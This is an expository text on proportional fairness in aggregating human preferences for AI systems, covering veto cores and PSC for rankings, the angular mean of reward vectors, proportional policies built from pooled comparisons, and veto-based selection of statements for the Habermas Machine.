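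Whether people would prefer the results depends on how well the prompted models represent them. Blair and Larson compared the models' scores with the ratings of 42 people who had written their opinions on abortion and rated five statements. The scores correlated with the ratings, and more closely when the prompt included more of a person's opinion. Even with the full text, the researchers call the correlation "somewhat low". They recommend using the statements as material for further discussion rather than as binding decisions.

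### What rankings alone allow

All of this assumes that the developer knows each voter's returns, at least after rescaling. Developers who collect only rankings of outputs can't guarantee core stability. In the running example, the rankings show that 60 voters prefer a and 40 prefer b. If each voter values only their favourite, only p = 0.6 is core stable. But if the minority is indifferent and ranks b first only to break a tie, all the voters together would object to p = 0.6, because always playing a helps the majority and leaves the minority no worse off. No single p is core stable in both cases.

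Ebadian and colleagues use the ratios from the Nash proof to measure how close a rule can get. A policy π's proportional fairness is the highest average ratio u_i(π′)/u_i(π) that any alternative π′ achieves. The policy with the highest Nash welfare scores 1, which is the best possible. A rule that uses only rankings has to keep the score low for every set of utilities consistent with them. In the running example, the best choice for such a rule is p = 0.55, which has a worst-case score of 1.49.

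With m options, some rule always keeps the score at or below

2(1 + ln 2m),

and for some rankings no rule can do better than ½ log₂ m. For 1,000 options, these bounds are about 17 and 5. Ebadian and colleagues first proved in 2022 that logarithmic growth is the best possible for proportional fairness. In a later version, they proved the same for approximating Nash welfare and the core.

An example with eight voters shows the reason for the limit. Each voter has a different first choice. Their second choices are spread over four options, each shared by two voters, and their third choices over two options, each shared by four. All eight have the same fourth choice. If the voters care only about their first choices, a fair rule should divide the probability among those eight options. If they would be equally happy with any of their top four, it should put all the probability on their shared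 fourth choice. The rankings are identical in both cases, so the rule has to hedge, and each further level of sharing adds another possibility to hedge against.

This limit applies to rankings of separate outputs, such as the comparisons used in RLHF. A voter's ranking of every mixture of those outputs contains much more information, because it shows the smallest chance of their favourite they would accept in place of a guaranteed second choice. It determines their rewards up to scale and an added constant, which is enough to calculate rescaled Nash welfare. The volume-based rules of Alamdari and colleagues already assume that the developer has this information.

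## How veto rights relate to proportional representation

The proportional veto core protects a group that wants to keep out options it strongly dislikes, while proportional representation, as in the election of a parliament, protects a group that wants to get in some options it likes.

Aziz and colleagues illustrate the difference with a buffet and a set of guidelines. At a buffet, every guest should find something to eat, and dishes they dislike do no harm because they can skip them. When a university department adopts ten guidelines for supervising PhD students, everyone has to follow all ten, so a few welcome guidelines may not make up for many bad ones. Jointly written statements resemble the guidelines. If the participants are polarised, including each group's favourite points could make the statement contradict itself.

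### Solid coalitions

The philosopher Michael Dummett gave the standard definition of proportional representation for ranked ballots in 1984. Voters form a solid coalition for a set of candidates if they all rank every candidate in the set above every candidate outside it. They may disagree about the order within the set. Suppose n voters elect a committee of k members. Proportionality for solid coalitions (PSC) requires that a solid coalition with more than

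ℓ · n/(k + 1)

voters gets at least ℓ committee members from its set, or the whole set if it has fewer than ℓ candidates.

Suppose five voters fill two seats from the candidates a₁, a₂, b₁ and b₂. Three voters rank them a₁, a₂, b₁, b₂. The fourth ranks them b₁, b₂, a₁, a₂, and the fifth ranks them b₂, b₁, a₁, a₂. A group needs more than 5/3 voters to get one seat and more than 10/3 to get two, so the three voters who prefer the a candidates get one seat and the two who prefer the b candidates get the other.

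Now suppose that one minority voter moves a₁ up a place, so that their ranking becomes b₁, a₁, b₂, a₂. The two minority voters no longer form a solid coalition for b₁ and b₂, and a committee of a₁ and a₂ satisfies PSC. That committee gives the minority no seat, although both its voters still prefer b₁ to either member.

A larger coalition can often spare one voter, because the others still form a solid coalition. But Bardal, Brill and colleagues (2025) found in *Proportional Representation in Practice* that many real voters don't rank their coalition's candidates together at the top. They studied 1,070 Scottish council elections, using a version of PSC with a slightly higher threshold of n/k voters per seat. Every possible committee satisfied it in 27.5% of the elections, and even a rule that lets a bare majority take every seat violated PSC in only nine. In one three-seat ward, 2,099 of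 the 5,132 voters put one of the two Labour candidates first, but only 1,624 ranked both above everyone else, partly because some voters ranked just one candidate. That was fewer than the 1,711 needed to guarantee a seat, though enough under the lower threshold of n/(k + 1).

### Vetoes over a ranking

In November 2026, Micha and Kizilkaya extended the veto core from a single winner to a complete ranking. A ranking must include every candidate, so a coalition's veto limits how high a candidate can be ranked instead of excluding it.

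The candidatewise version considers one candidate at a time. As before, let L be the set containing candidate c and every candidate that at least one member of coalition T ranks below c. With m candidates, T can keep c out of position r if

|L| < (|T|/n)(m − r + 1).

For first place, this is the same condition as in the original veto core. Further down the ranking, the right-hand side shrinks and blocking becomes harder.

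Micha and Kizilkaya give an example with five voters and four candidates:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | a, c, b, d |
| 2 | c, a, d, b |
| 3, 4 and 5 | b, d, a, c |

Suppose the collective ranking is b, d, a, c, the same as the majority's. Voters 1 and 2 both rank b and d below a and c, but they cannot block either one. To keep b out of first place, they would need L to have fewer than (2/5) × 4 = 1.6 candidates, but L contains both b and d because voter 1 ranks d below b. To keep d out of second place, they would need L to have fewer than 1.2 candidates, but L again contains both b and d because voter 2 ranks b below d.

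The setwise version closes this gap by considering several candidates together. Let X be a set of candidates that all stand in the top q positions. Let E be the number of candidates outside X that at least one member of T ranks below some member of X. Then T blocks the ranking if

E + 1 < (|T|/n)(m − q + 1).

Voters 1 and 2 block the ranking. If X is b and d, which fill the top two positions, then E is 0 because neither voter ranks a or c below b or d. The condition holds, since 1 < (2/5) × 3 = 1.2.

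Only the ranking b, a, d, c survives every setwise objection. The majority can keep a out of first place and c out of the top three. Voters 1, 3, 4 and 5 all prefer b to d and can keep d out of first place. So b must come first and c last, and a must come second because b and d can't both be in the top two. The majority's favourite comes first, and the minority gets one of its two preferred candidates in the top two.

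### Reversing the ballots

Reversing a ballot makes the voter's last choice their first. Micha and Kizilkaya prove that a collective ranking satisfies the setwise condition exactly when the reversed ranking satisfies a strengthened form of PSC on the reversed ballots. This form of PSC applies to the top candidate, the top two, the top three and so on in the reversed ranking, treating each set as a committee.

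In the example, voters 1 and 2 now rank b and d above a and c, so they form a solid coalition. Two of five voters are enough to claim one of two seats, so their objection to having both b and d near the top has become a claim to have one of them there. The blocked ranking becomes c, a, d, b, which fails to meet the claim because neither b nor d is in the top two. The surviving ranking becomes c, d, a, b, which meets it.

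The strengthened form, robust PSC, also protects almost-solid coalitions. An outside candidate disrupts a coalition's agreement on a set X of candidates if at least one voter in the coalition ranks that candidate above some candidate in X. If the coalition has more than ℓ · n/(k + 1) voters and D outside candidates disrupt its agreement, it gets at least ℓ − D candidates from X, or all of X if X has fewer than ℓ − D. Each disrupting candidate therefore lowers the guarantee by at most one seat, however many of the coalition's voters rank that candidate highly.

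The proof matches the two conditions term by term. If all of X stands in the top q positions of the original ranking, none of X is in the top k = m − q of the reversed one. The E candidates that some member ranked below part of X are now the D candidates that disrupt the agreement. The blocking condition becomes

|T| > (D + 1) · n/(k + 1).

The coalition is therefore large enough for D + 1 seats and loses at most D of them, so it should have at least one member of X in the top k. It has none there.

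Robust PSC can guarantee a group more of its own candidates than ordinary PSC does when members disagree about an outside candidate. Suppose 100 voters fill eight seats. A majority of 60 prefers candidates a₁ to a₈, and a minority of 40 prefers b₁ to b₈. Each seat takes more than 11.1 voters, so the minority is large enough for three. Half the minority ranks a₁ first and the other half ranks a₁ last, but their ballots otherwise agree. The 40 voters therefore don't form a solid coalition for any set smaller than the full list. Each half is only large enough for one seat, and electing a₁ satisfies the half that ranks a₁ first. Ordinary PSC therefore guarantees the minority only one b candidate, while robust PSC deducts one of the three seats for a₁ and guarantees two.

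The deduction cannot be smaller in general. Suppose three voters elect two of three candidates, and their rankings are a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b. Together the voters can claim two seats. For any pair of candidates X, some voter ranks the third candidate first, so one outsider disrupts the agreement. If this reduced their claim by less than a full seat, the committee would have to contain both members of every pair, which would take three seats.

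Small minorities gain little from robust PSC. A coalition that can claim only one seat loses that claim if any member favours an outside candidate, so the minority in the two-seat example still gets nothing. A larger group also loses everything if each member favours a different outsider and there are more outsiders than seats the group can claim.

### Finding and checking a fair ranking

An obvious approach is to run veto by consumption once and rank the candidates in reverse order of elimination. Micha and Kizilkaya prove that this always satisfies the candidatewise condition but can violate the setwise one. In their five-voter example, it eliminates c, then a, then d, which gives the blocked ranking b, d, a, c. Voter 2 uses every veto against b, but b still ranks first.

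The remedy is to place only the winner, remove it and start again with the remaining candidates. Once b is gone, voter 2 joins voter 1 in vetoing d. Candidate a then wins the second round and d wins the third, so the final order is b, a, d, c.

Micha and Kizilkaya prove that this works by way of the reversed problem. They ask a committee rule to elect all but one of the candidates, place the rejected candidate last, and repeat with the others. Aziz, Lederer and colleagues (2024), in *Committee Monotonicity and Proportional Representation for Ranked Preferences*, had used this method to build rankings whose every top section satisfies ordinary PSC. Micha and Kizilkaya show that two committee rules also deliver the robust version in polynomial time:

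- Ordered Phragmén mirrors veto by consumption. Voters consume their favourite remaining candidates at equal speed, and the rule elects candidates in the order in which they run out.
- The single transferable vote (STV), which Ireland and Malta use for national elections, elects candidates whose support exceeds a quota and passes their surplus votes to the voters' next choices. When nobody reaches the quota, it eliminates the weakest candidate and transfers those votes.

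To get a ranking that respects setwise vetoes, a developer can reverse the ballots, apply either method and reverse the result. With Ordered Phragmén, this procedure is the same as repeating veto by consumption.

Checking an existing ranking is harder. Micha and Kizilkaya prove that deciding whether it satisfies robust PSC at every length is coNP-complete. A critic can quickly prove a violation by naming the coalition and the set of candidates, but no known method quickly finds or rules out a violation in every case. Checking for setwise vetoes is just as hard, because reversing a ranking is easy.

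A stricter condition is easier to check. It requires the guarantee to still hold after any number of candidates are removed from the bottom of the ranking, and it can be tested with one maximum-flow calculation per position. Both repeated methods satisfy this condition, so a developer who uses either one can prove that the result is fair. Another ranking that fails the stricter test may still satisfy robust PSC. Aziz and colleagues arrived at the same robust condition in their work on committees. They show that checking a committee on behalf of one named group of voters is also fast, so an auditor can run this check for a particular minority.

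### One outcome, a mixture or a ranking

If a system must choose one indivisible outcome, there is only one seat, and PSC guarantees it only to a solid coalition of more than half the voters. A minority can still hold a veto if there are enough options, as the 40% did in the earlier example with five options.

The same contrast appears when voters only say which options they approve. Halpern, Procaccia and Suksompong (2025), in *The Proportional Veto Principle for Approval Ballots*, point out that the usual representation axioms guarantee nothing meaningful when there is a single winner. Their rule gives each voter the same number of penalty points, divided equally among the options that voter disapproves, and chooses the option with the fewest points. If 41% of the voters each approve at least 60% of the options, at least one of them will approve the winner, even if there is no option they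 all approve.

A mixture can give a minority both a veto and a share of the outcome. In the two-action example, stopping the system from playing *a* more than 60% of the time is the same as making it play *b* at least 40% of the time. With more actions, the two rights are no longer equivalent. In the earlier example with three voters and three actions, core stability guarantees each voter a larger share than the veto core does.

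A ranking can also provide both veto rights and proportional representation. In the five-voter example, the ranking b, a, d, c respects every setwise veto and satisfies PSC at every length. But the minority benefits from a's second place only if the system uses more than the first entry, for instance by showing several answers.

Proportional representation can also lower a compromise candidate's rank. Micha and Kizilkaya describe four voters who each have a different first choice and all rank a fifth candidate, x, second. Under PSC, each voter's first choice must be in the top four, so x comes last. If the voters were choosing a single winner, x would always be in the veto core, because no two voters prefer the same candidate to x.

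The two rights sometimes conflict. Suppose five voters rank four candidates, two of them put x first, and two others put x last. PSC requires x to be in the top two, since two voters are enough for one of two seats. The veto condition keeps x out of the top two because L contains only x, and its size, 1, is less than 1.2, so no ranking can satisfy both. Halpern and colleagues prove a similar conflict for approval ballots, where the strongest possible veto protection is incompatible with even a weak form of representation for every committee size above one. A mixture has more room for compromise because it can choose x some of the time. For committees, Aziz and colleagues leave open whether approximate versions of the two rights can both hold.

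## Combining reward functions so that each group gets its share of agreement

The veto rules for rankings treat each list of candidates separately, but many automated systems rank every new list with the same formula. A food charity's software, for instance, might rank the organisations that could receive each donation by distance, local poverty and time since the last delivery. The weights on these factors then determine thousands of rankings, and a group that dislikes the weights can lose every time.

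### A share of agreement

Baharav and colleagues describe each item by a list of numbers, its features, and each group's values by a list of weights, called a scoring vector. A group's reward function is linear, multiplying each of an item's features by the corresponding weight and adding the results to get a score. Multiplying all of a group's weights by the same positive number doesn't change how the group ranks items, so only the vector's direction matters. The researchers therefore scale every vector to length 1, which makes each group a point on a sphere.

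A group agrees with the collective ranking on a pair of items if both place the same item higher. The group's individual proportionality level is

(fraction of pairs on which it agrees) / (its share of the population).

A rule is individually proportional in the long run if every group's level, averaged over many batches of items, is at least 1. For a group with 40% of the voters, this means the ranking must match the group's preferences on at least 40% of pairs on average. No rule can guarantee a higher level. If two groups of equal size want opposite rankings, the ranking can order each pair the way only one of them prefers, so they can't both get their way on more than half of the pairs.

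This standard is easy to meet for small groups. A random ranking agrees with everyone on half of all pairs on average, so it satisfies any group with up to half the voters. A scoring vector at right angles to every voter's does the same, even though it ranks items by something no voter cares about. The standard also counts voters as a group only if their vectors are identical. If 40 of 100 voters have slightly different weights, each is guaranteed agreement on only 1% of pairs. Proportionality for solid coalitions also protects voters who prefer the same set of candidates to all others but order that set differently.

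### Why averaging the weights fails

The usual way to combine scoring vectors is to take their arithmetic mean, weighted by group size. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues did this in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017), averaging the vectors of 1.3 million voters. The voters had made 18 million comparisons in total on the Moral Machine, a website that asks visitors whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident.

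Averaging linear reward functions is the same as adding them up, so it has the same majority problem. Suppose 60% of users want a chatbot's answers to be as formal as possible and 40% want them as informal as possible. Their vectors are v and −v, and the mean is

0.6v − 0.4v = 0.2v.

Scaled to length 1, this is v. The system ranks every pair as the majority would, and the minority's level is zero.

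The same thing happens to a lesser degree when groups disagree less. To measure it, take two items and subtract one's features from the other's. A group prefers the first item if this difference points to the same side as the group's vector. Two groups whose vectors are an angle θ apart disagree only if the difference falls in one of two opposite wedges, each θ wide. If differences are equally likely to point in any direction, the groups therefore agree on a fraction

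1 − θ/180°

of pairs. Identical vectors agree on every pair, vectors at right angles agree on half, and opposite vectors agree on none.

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, showed that, with two groups, the arithmetic mean gives the minority less than its share of the disputed pairs, and that the shortfall grows as the groups disagree more. With a 60/40 split, the minority wins 37% of disputed pairs when the groups' vectors are 90° apart, 26% at 150° and 11% at 170°. If the groups can misreport their weights to get a better result, their reports don't always settle into a stable pattern (a pure-strategy equilibrium), but whenever they do, the majority wins every dispute.

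### Averaging the angles

The arithmetic mean, once scaled to length 1, is the point on the sphere with the smallest weighted sum of squared straight-line distances to the groups' vectors. Baharav and colleagues replace those distances with angles. The angular mean is the scoring vector that minimises

Σ (share of group i) × (angle to group i's vector)².

For two groups with a 60/40 split and an angle θ between their vectors, the angular mean is 0.4θ from the majority's vector and 0.6θ from the minority's. The minority wins exactly 40% of the disputed pairs, whatever the angle. In the formality example, θ is 180°, so the angular mean is 72° from the majority's vector and 108° from the minority's. By the agreement formula, the majority gets 60% of pairs and the minority 40%.

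The angular mean reaches this result by turning towards some other feature, because no vector lies "between" v and −v. If the only other feature is the length of the answer, which neither group cares about, the angular mean gives formality a weight of 0.31 and length a weight of 0.95. The system then ranks answers mostly by length, as a substitute for tossing a coin, and an arbitrary tie-break decides whether longer or shorter answers come first. This may be acceptable for a chatbot, but it would be harder to defend if the other feature were a patient's age. When two groups are not exactly opposed, the angular mean lies on the shortest arc between them and respects every preference they share.

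Baharav and colleagues prove that the angular mean is individually proportional in the long run for any number of groups and features. Agreement is 1 − θ/180°, so a group with share s gets its due if the mean lies within

(1 − s) × 180°

of its vector. Other researchers had shown in 2015 that this holds on a circle, which covers the case of two features. The new proof extends it to spheres of any dimension.

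The proof works by contradiction. For a group with 40% of the voters, the limit is 108°. Suppose the angular mean were 120° away. Draw the great circle through the mean and the group's vector, and move along it away from the group by twice the group's share of 180°, which is 144°. This leads around the far side of the sphere to a point only 96° from the group. The angles to other groups may grow, but only so much, because the third side of a triangle on a sphere is never longer than in a flat triangle with the same two sides and the same angle between them. These limits include terms that depend on the direction of each group, which cancel out because the mean was already at a minimum. In radians, with θ now the angle from the mean to the group, the weighted sum of squared angles changes by at most

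4πs((1 − s)π − θ).

This is negative whenever θ is over the limit. The new point would therefore have a smaller sum than the supposed minimum, which is impossible.

The proof applies to the true minimum, which can be difficult to find because the angular mean has no known formula and the sum can have several local minima. Programs usually start from the arithmetic mean and improve it step by step. A small error does little harm, since with a vector that is 9° off, any group loses agreement on at most 5% of pairs.

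Under the angular mean, a group can gain agreement by misreporting its vector. Suppose the two groups' true vectors are 90° apart and the majority is honest. If the minority is honest too, it agrees with the result on 70% of pairs. If it instead reports a vector 135° from the majority's, the mean moves to 36° from its true vector and its agreement rises to 80%.

### Which items the system ranks

The theorem assumes that the distribution of items is spherically symmetric, meaning that items of a given length are equally likely to point in any direction. This is only approximately true when the features are independent population percentiles, because they fill a cube, and a cube has corners. Baharav and colleagues say that the assumption holds for such features, but the error changes each group's agreement by less than a tenth of a percentage point in the 60/40 example.

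Correlated features matter more, because if formal answers are nearly always long, a ranking by length is also a ranking by formality, and the coin toss becomes biased. A developer can correct for simple correlations by first transforming the features so that they are uncorrelated and equally spread out, and transforming the groups' weights to match. Baharav and colleagues tested the angular mean without this correction, on items stretched along one direction, and report that it remained proportional on their real-world data. If all items lie on one line, no scoring vector can help, because every vector produces either one order or its reverse.

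### Agreement within each batch

A group that gets its share over a year may still get nothing on a particular day. Per-batch proportionality is the level of the worst-off group in each batch, averaged over all batches. Baharav and colleagues prove that no fixed scoring vector can always reach a level of 1 on this measure.

The proof uses two opposed groups, the smaller of which is entitled to exactly one pair per batch. If the smaller group wins no pair, the minimum level is 0. If it wins at least one, the larger group gets at most its own share, so the minimum is at most 1. Occasionally, the items in a batch lie almost on a line and one group loses every pair, so the average minimum is below 1.

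The shortfall shrinks as batches grow, because a large batch is a better sample of all pairs. With n groups, m items and a smallest share of s, the per-batch level is below the long-run level by at most

(1/s) × √(ln n / m)

when m is even. For a 60/40 split, this is 0.66 with 10 items, 0.21 with 100 and 0.07 with 1,000. A related bound covers single batches. If a group agrees on 40% of pairs in the long run, the chance that it agrees on less than 20% in a batch of 100 items is under 2%.

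Proportional Sequential Borda avoids the impossibility by giving up the fixed formula. *Proportional Representation in Rank Aggregation* (Lederer, 2025) introduced it to combine several rankings into one. Each group ranks the batch by its own weights. The rule puts the item with the highest Borda score in first place, counting each group's points in proportion to its voting weight. It then reduces each group's voting weight according to how much the group contributed to the winner's score, and repeats with the remaining items.

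In the earlier five-option example, 60% of voters rank a, b, c, d, e and 40% rank them in reverse. There are ten pairs, so the groups start with voting weights of 6 and 4, and each placement uses up as much weight as the number of pairs it settles. Item a wins first place with the majority's support alone, which uses up 4 of the majority's weight. The minority now has more weight, so e comes second and uses up 3 of the minority's weight. Item b comes third, using the majority's last 2, then d comes fourth, using the minority's last 1, and c comes last. The ranking a, e, b, d, c agrees with the majority on six pairs and with the minority on four.

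Baharav and colleagues note that this rule gives every group its share of pairs in every batch, rounded down to a whole number. However, the order of two items can depend on what else is in the batch. In the example, e ranks above d, but in a batch of only d and e, the majority would win and d would come first. No single set of weights would produce both results.

### Tests on moral and charitable priorities

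Baharav and colleagues compared five rules on three main datasets. In the Moral Machine data, which have 24 features, the voters are 137 countries, each represented by one vector fitted to all the answers from that country. The kidney data come from 404 people who chose which of two patients should receive a transplant, based on eight features. The food rescue data come from 19 people who chose between organisations that could receive a donation, based on seven features. Every voter counted equally, so a small country had as much weight as a large one. They then ranked artificial items in 2,000 batches of ten, with the items drawn evenly from all directions.

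On the full data, the choice of rule hardly mattered. The worst-off voter's long-run level was 11 under every rule for food rescue, 111 under every rule for the Moral Machine, and between 132 and 135 for kidneys. Voters mostly agreed, with an average angle between two voters of 21° for the Moral Machine and about 60° for the other two datasets. The arithmetic and angular means were at most 1.2° apart. Baharav and colleagues also prove that if every voter's vector lies within 15° of some common direction, the two means differ by less than 1.5°.

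To create more conflict, the researchers kept only the two features on which the voters' vectors were most spread out. For kidneys, these were a patient's history of alcoholism and criminal record. The table gives the worst-off voter's long-run level, followed by the percentage of pairs on which that voter agrees with the ranking. The geometric median is the vector with the smallest sum of unsquared distances to the voters' vectors.

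| Rule | Food rescue | Kidneys | Moral Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 1.9 (10%) | 0.3 (0.07%) | 0.4 (0.3%) |
| Geometric median | 0.7 (4%) | 4.5 (1.1%) | 0.9 (0.7%) |
| Angular mean | 2.8 (15%) | 3.3 (0.8%) | 1.9 (1.4%) |
| Borda | 1.7 (9%) | 11 (2.7%) | 4.5 (3.3%) |
| Proportional Sequential Borda | 5.7 (30%) | 76 (19%) | 30 (22%) |

The angular mean met the standard on all three datasets, while the arithmetic mean fell short on two. But meeting the standard can mean little for an individual, because one of 404 voters is entitled to agreement on only 0.25% of pairs. A voter at a level of 3.3 still gets a ranking that is almost exactly the reverse of their own. Ordinary Borda did better than the angular mean on two of the three datasets, probably because it can adapt to each batch. Proportional Sequential Borda did far better than the other rules on all three.

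The angular mean's advantage was clearer when the researchers selected small sets of voters who formed a few widely separated clusters. As they added voters, the worst-off voter's level under the angular mean rose roughly in proportion to the number of voters, so that voter kept about the same percentage of pairs. Under the arithmetic mean, the geometric median and Borda, the level stayed near or below 1, so the percentage shrank.

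Results also depended on the voters' weights. When Baharav and colleagues drew these at random, the angular mean still did much better than the arithmetic mean on the two-feature kidney data (3.4 against 0.5), but the arithmetic mean had the higher long-run level on the Moral Machine data (2.4 against 1.5).

### When only pooled comparisons are available

All these rules need to know each voter's weights, but developers of language models often have only pooled, anonymous comparisons. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, ask how much proportionality such data allow. They define a group as everyone who ranks the same output first, and they want a policy with four properties:

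- Monotonicity: if an output moves up in someone's ranking, its probability does not fall.
- Pareto efficiency: if everyone prefers one output to another, the policy produces the preferred one at least as often.
- Population-proportional alignment: the probability of each group's favourite is at least some fraction α of the group's share. At α = 1, every favourite gets its group's full share.
- Population-bounded manipulability: a group that misreports its preferences can't push its favourite above a limit that depends on the group's share, and the limit is below 100% unless the group is the whole population.

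Picking a random voter and producing their favourite output would satisfy all four, with α = 1. But the number of voters who favour each output can't be worked out from pooled comparisons. Kim and colleagues give an example with three outputs and two populations. In the first population, a third of the voters rank the outputs 1, 2, 3; a third rank them 2, 1, 3; and a third rank them 3, 1, 2. In the second, two thirds rank them 1, 2, 3 and a third rank them 3, 2, 1. Both populations produce the same percentages for every pair, yet output 2 is the favourite of a third of the voters in the first and of nobody in the second.

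The data do set an upper limit on each group's size. Everyone whose favourite is output i prefers it to every rival, so the group can't be larger than

u_i = the lowest percentage of people who prefer i to any single rival.

Kim and colleagues give each output a probability in proportion to this limit:

π(i) = u_i / (sum of all the limits).

In the running example of 60 voters against 40, the limits are 0.6 and 0.4, so the policy chooses *a* 60% of the time. Adding the clumsier wording *b′* made pooled reward fitting drop *a*, but here *a* keeps its 60%, because everyone prefers *b* to *b′* and the limit for *b′* is therefore zero.

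In the example with three outputs, the limits are 2/3, 1/3 and 1/3, and the policy chooses the outputs with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Every group in both populations gets at least three quarters of its share. In general, α is at least 1 divided by the sum of the limits, which a developer can calculate from the data.

The guarantee weakens as outputs are added. If people are evenly split on every pair of M outputs, pooled comparisons give no reason to favour any output, even though one could be the favourite of half the people and the last choice of the other half. A policy that treats all outputs alike gives that output a probability of 1/M instead of 1/2, so α is 2/M. Kim and colleagues prove that no method based on pooled comparisons can guarantee a higher α. Their own rule always reaches 2/M, because the limits for any two outputs add up to at most 1, so the limits for all M outputs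 add up to at most M/2.

Similar outputs can also distort the shares. If b′ were exactly as good as b, with people split evenly between the two, the limits would be 0.6, 0.4 and 0.4. The policy would then choose a only 43% of the time, although 60% of voters would still rank a first.

Kim and colleagues prove that misreporting can't raise the probability of a group's favourite above (1 + w)/2, where w is the group's share. For a group of 40%, the limit is 70%. Like other rules that share influence, a rule with an α above zero can't always pick a Condorcet winner. Developers who want to lean towards majority rule can multiply each u_i by e^(βu_i) before calculating the probabilities. In the running example, β = 5 raises the probability of a from 60% to 80%, and a very large β gives the majority everything.

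### Tests on films and language models

Kim and colleagues first tested the rule on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. They compared it with RLHF and with Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), which looks for a policy that no other policy beats on average in head-to-head comparisons. People preferred RLHF's recommendations over a randomly chosen film 78% of the time, and NLHF's 77% of the time, but both methods had an α of zero, so each never recommended the favourite of at least one group. With β = 0, the proportional rule had an α of 0.49, and people preferred its recommendations over a randomly chosen film 60% of the time.

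The researchers then trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and compared their method with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common alternative to RLHF that does not use a separate reward function. One test asked for a favourite colour out of ten, with preferences from 1,000 simulated people. The other two used general instructions and two simulated groups, with shares of 80% and 20%, that wanted different levels of expertise or different styles. Win rates are measured against the model before training.

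| Test | α, proportional rule | α, DPO | Win rate, proportional rule | Win rate, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | 0.09 | 0.00 | 62% | 86% |
| Expertise | 0.14 | 0.13 | 76% | 77% |
| Style | 0.50 | 0.38 | 84% | 85% |

The proportional rule had the higher α each time, but the trained models fell well short of the theoretical values. With ten colours, the rule guarantees an α of at least 0.2, and even choosing colours uniformly at random would give at least 0.1. With two groups, α should be 1. If the minority was the group that lost out, as seems likely from the high win rates, an α of 0.14 means it got its preferred level of expertise in about 3% of answers instead of 20%. The usual penalty for drifting from the starting policy may explain part of the gap. Kim and colleagues also say that using another language model to classify the answers added noise in the last two tests.

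A developer who knows which groups each user belongs to may not need a shared policy. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, train one model that answers users differently according to their groups, which may overlap. Their method needs only one comparison per user, though it needs more data in total when groups are small. In a test with people's ratings of four coffees, the best single mix for the worst-off group was worth on average 1.08 times what that group got under their method, compared with 1.28 times under NLHF. In the running example, such a model could give a to the 60 voters and b to the other 40. A kidney or a food donation has only one recipient, so the groups still have to share a single ranking in those cases.

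## Finding common-ground statements with a language model

A group that wants to publish one joint statement can't list every text that someone could write, but a language model can write as many samples as the group needs. Chooi and colleagues use such samples to find a statement in the proportional veto core. They had in mind the Habermas Machine, a system in which a model already drafts statements and a voting rule chooses among them.

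### The Habermas Machine

Researchers at Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine to help small groups find common ground on political questions. They named it after Jürgen Habermas, the theorist who proposed that rational people would reach agreement if they could deliberate under ideal conditions. About five participants each write a short private opinion, for example on whether to lower the voting age to 16. The machine then holds two rounds of voting:

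1. One language model drafts 16 group statements from the opinions. A second model predicts how each participant would rank the drafts, and a voting rule uses these predictions to pick one.
2. Once the machine has produced four statements in this way, the participants rank them, and the same rule picks the winner.

The participants then criticise the winning statement, and the machine produces revised versions for them to rank.

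*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) compared the machine with human mediators in 75 groups. One member of each group received training as a mediator and a bonus for each statement the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. In other groups that used the machine, the margin between the larger and smaller sides of the argument grew by about eight percentage points. The margin didn't change in groups whose members only read one another's opinions.

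Both rounds of voting use the Schulze method, which *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) describes as a form of ranked-choice voting. The method compares every pair of statements by majority vote, and a statement that beats all the others wins. If the majorities form a cycle, the method compares chains of victories, measuring each chain's strength by its narrowest victory. The method is clone independent, so several near-identical drafts don't split the vote.

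Chooi and colleagues object that the Schulze method is majoritarian. It meets the Condorcet criterion, and if a majority prefers every statement in some set to all the others, the winner comes from that set. In the earlier example with five options, 60% of voters rank them a, b, c, d, e and 40% rank them in reverse. The Schulze method picks a, the minority's last choice, while the veto core contains only b and c. The Schulze method would still pick a if the split were 51 to 49.

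Tessler and colleagues found that minorities influenced the statements. They converted opinions and statements into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and estimated how much each side contributed. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and had a weight of 0.29 in the first group statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. But these are averages, and Chooi and colleagues want a guarantee that holds in every group.

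Changing only the machine's voting rule could provide that guarantee. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* notes that developers could adjust the rule to give minority views more weight. It adds that the machine has no special mechanism for producing diverse drafts, and no voting rule can pick a compromise that the model never wrote. *Habermolt* (2026), a later system in which AI agents write and rank statements for their users, still picks the winner by the Schulze method.

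### Critical epsilon

Chooi and colleagues measure the size of a set of texts by the chance that the model's next sample falls in it, so a coalition's power to block a statement depends on what the model tends to write. With no slack, 30% of the voters can block a statement if they all prefer every text in some set to it and that set makes up more than 70% of the model's output. A slack of ε = 0.05 raises the 70% threshold to 75%.

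A statement's critical epsilon is the smallest slack at which no coalition blocks it. Each coalition's score is its share of the voters plus the share of texts that all its members prefer to the statement, minus 1. The critical epsilon is the highest of these scores, or zero if none is positive. Zero means that the statement is in the core without any slack. A higher value means that some coalition is further from having its proportional influence.

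Suppose a model writes each of the five options equally often. The minority has 40% of the voters and prefers the other four options, which make up 80% of the texts, to a. The critical epsilon of a is therefore 0.4 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.2. It is 0.2 for d, 0.4 for e, and zero for b and c. A version of the earlier maximum-flow test gives the critical epsilon directly when the list of options is finite.

### Letting random voters strike out samples

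The algorithm needs only samples from the model and answers from randomly chosen voters:

1. Have the model write a number of statements.
2. Draw a voter at random and ask which of the remaining statements they like least.
3. Remove that statement.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until one statement is left.

The same voter may come up more than once, and each draw then counts as a separate voter.

The last statement is always in the core of the sample, for the same reason as under Serial Veto. If a coalition accounts for 40 of the 99 draws that reduce 100 statements to one, there are at most 59 statements that all its members could prefer to the last one, and they would need 60 to block it.

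The harder part is showing that the result holds for the whole population and everything the model might write. Suppose a sampled statement is outside the core with slack ε. Then some coalition blocks it with a set of texts its members prefer. If the random draws underrepresent that coalition and that set by no more than ε/4 each, the coalition also blocks the statement within the sample, so it can't be the survivor.

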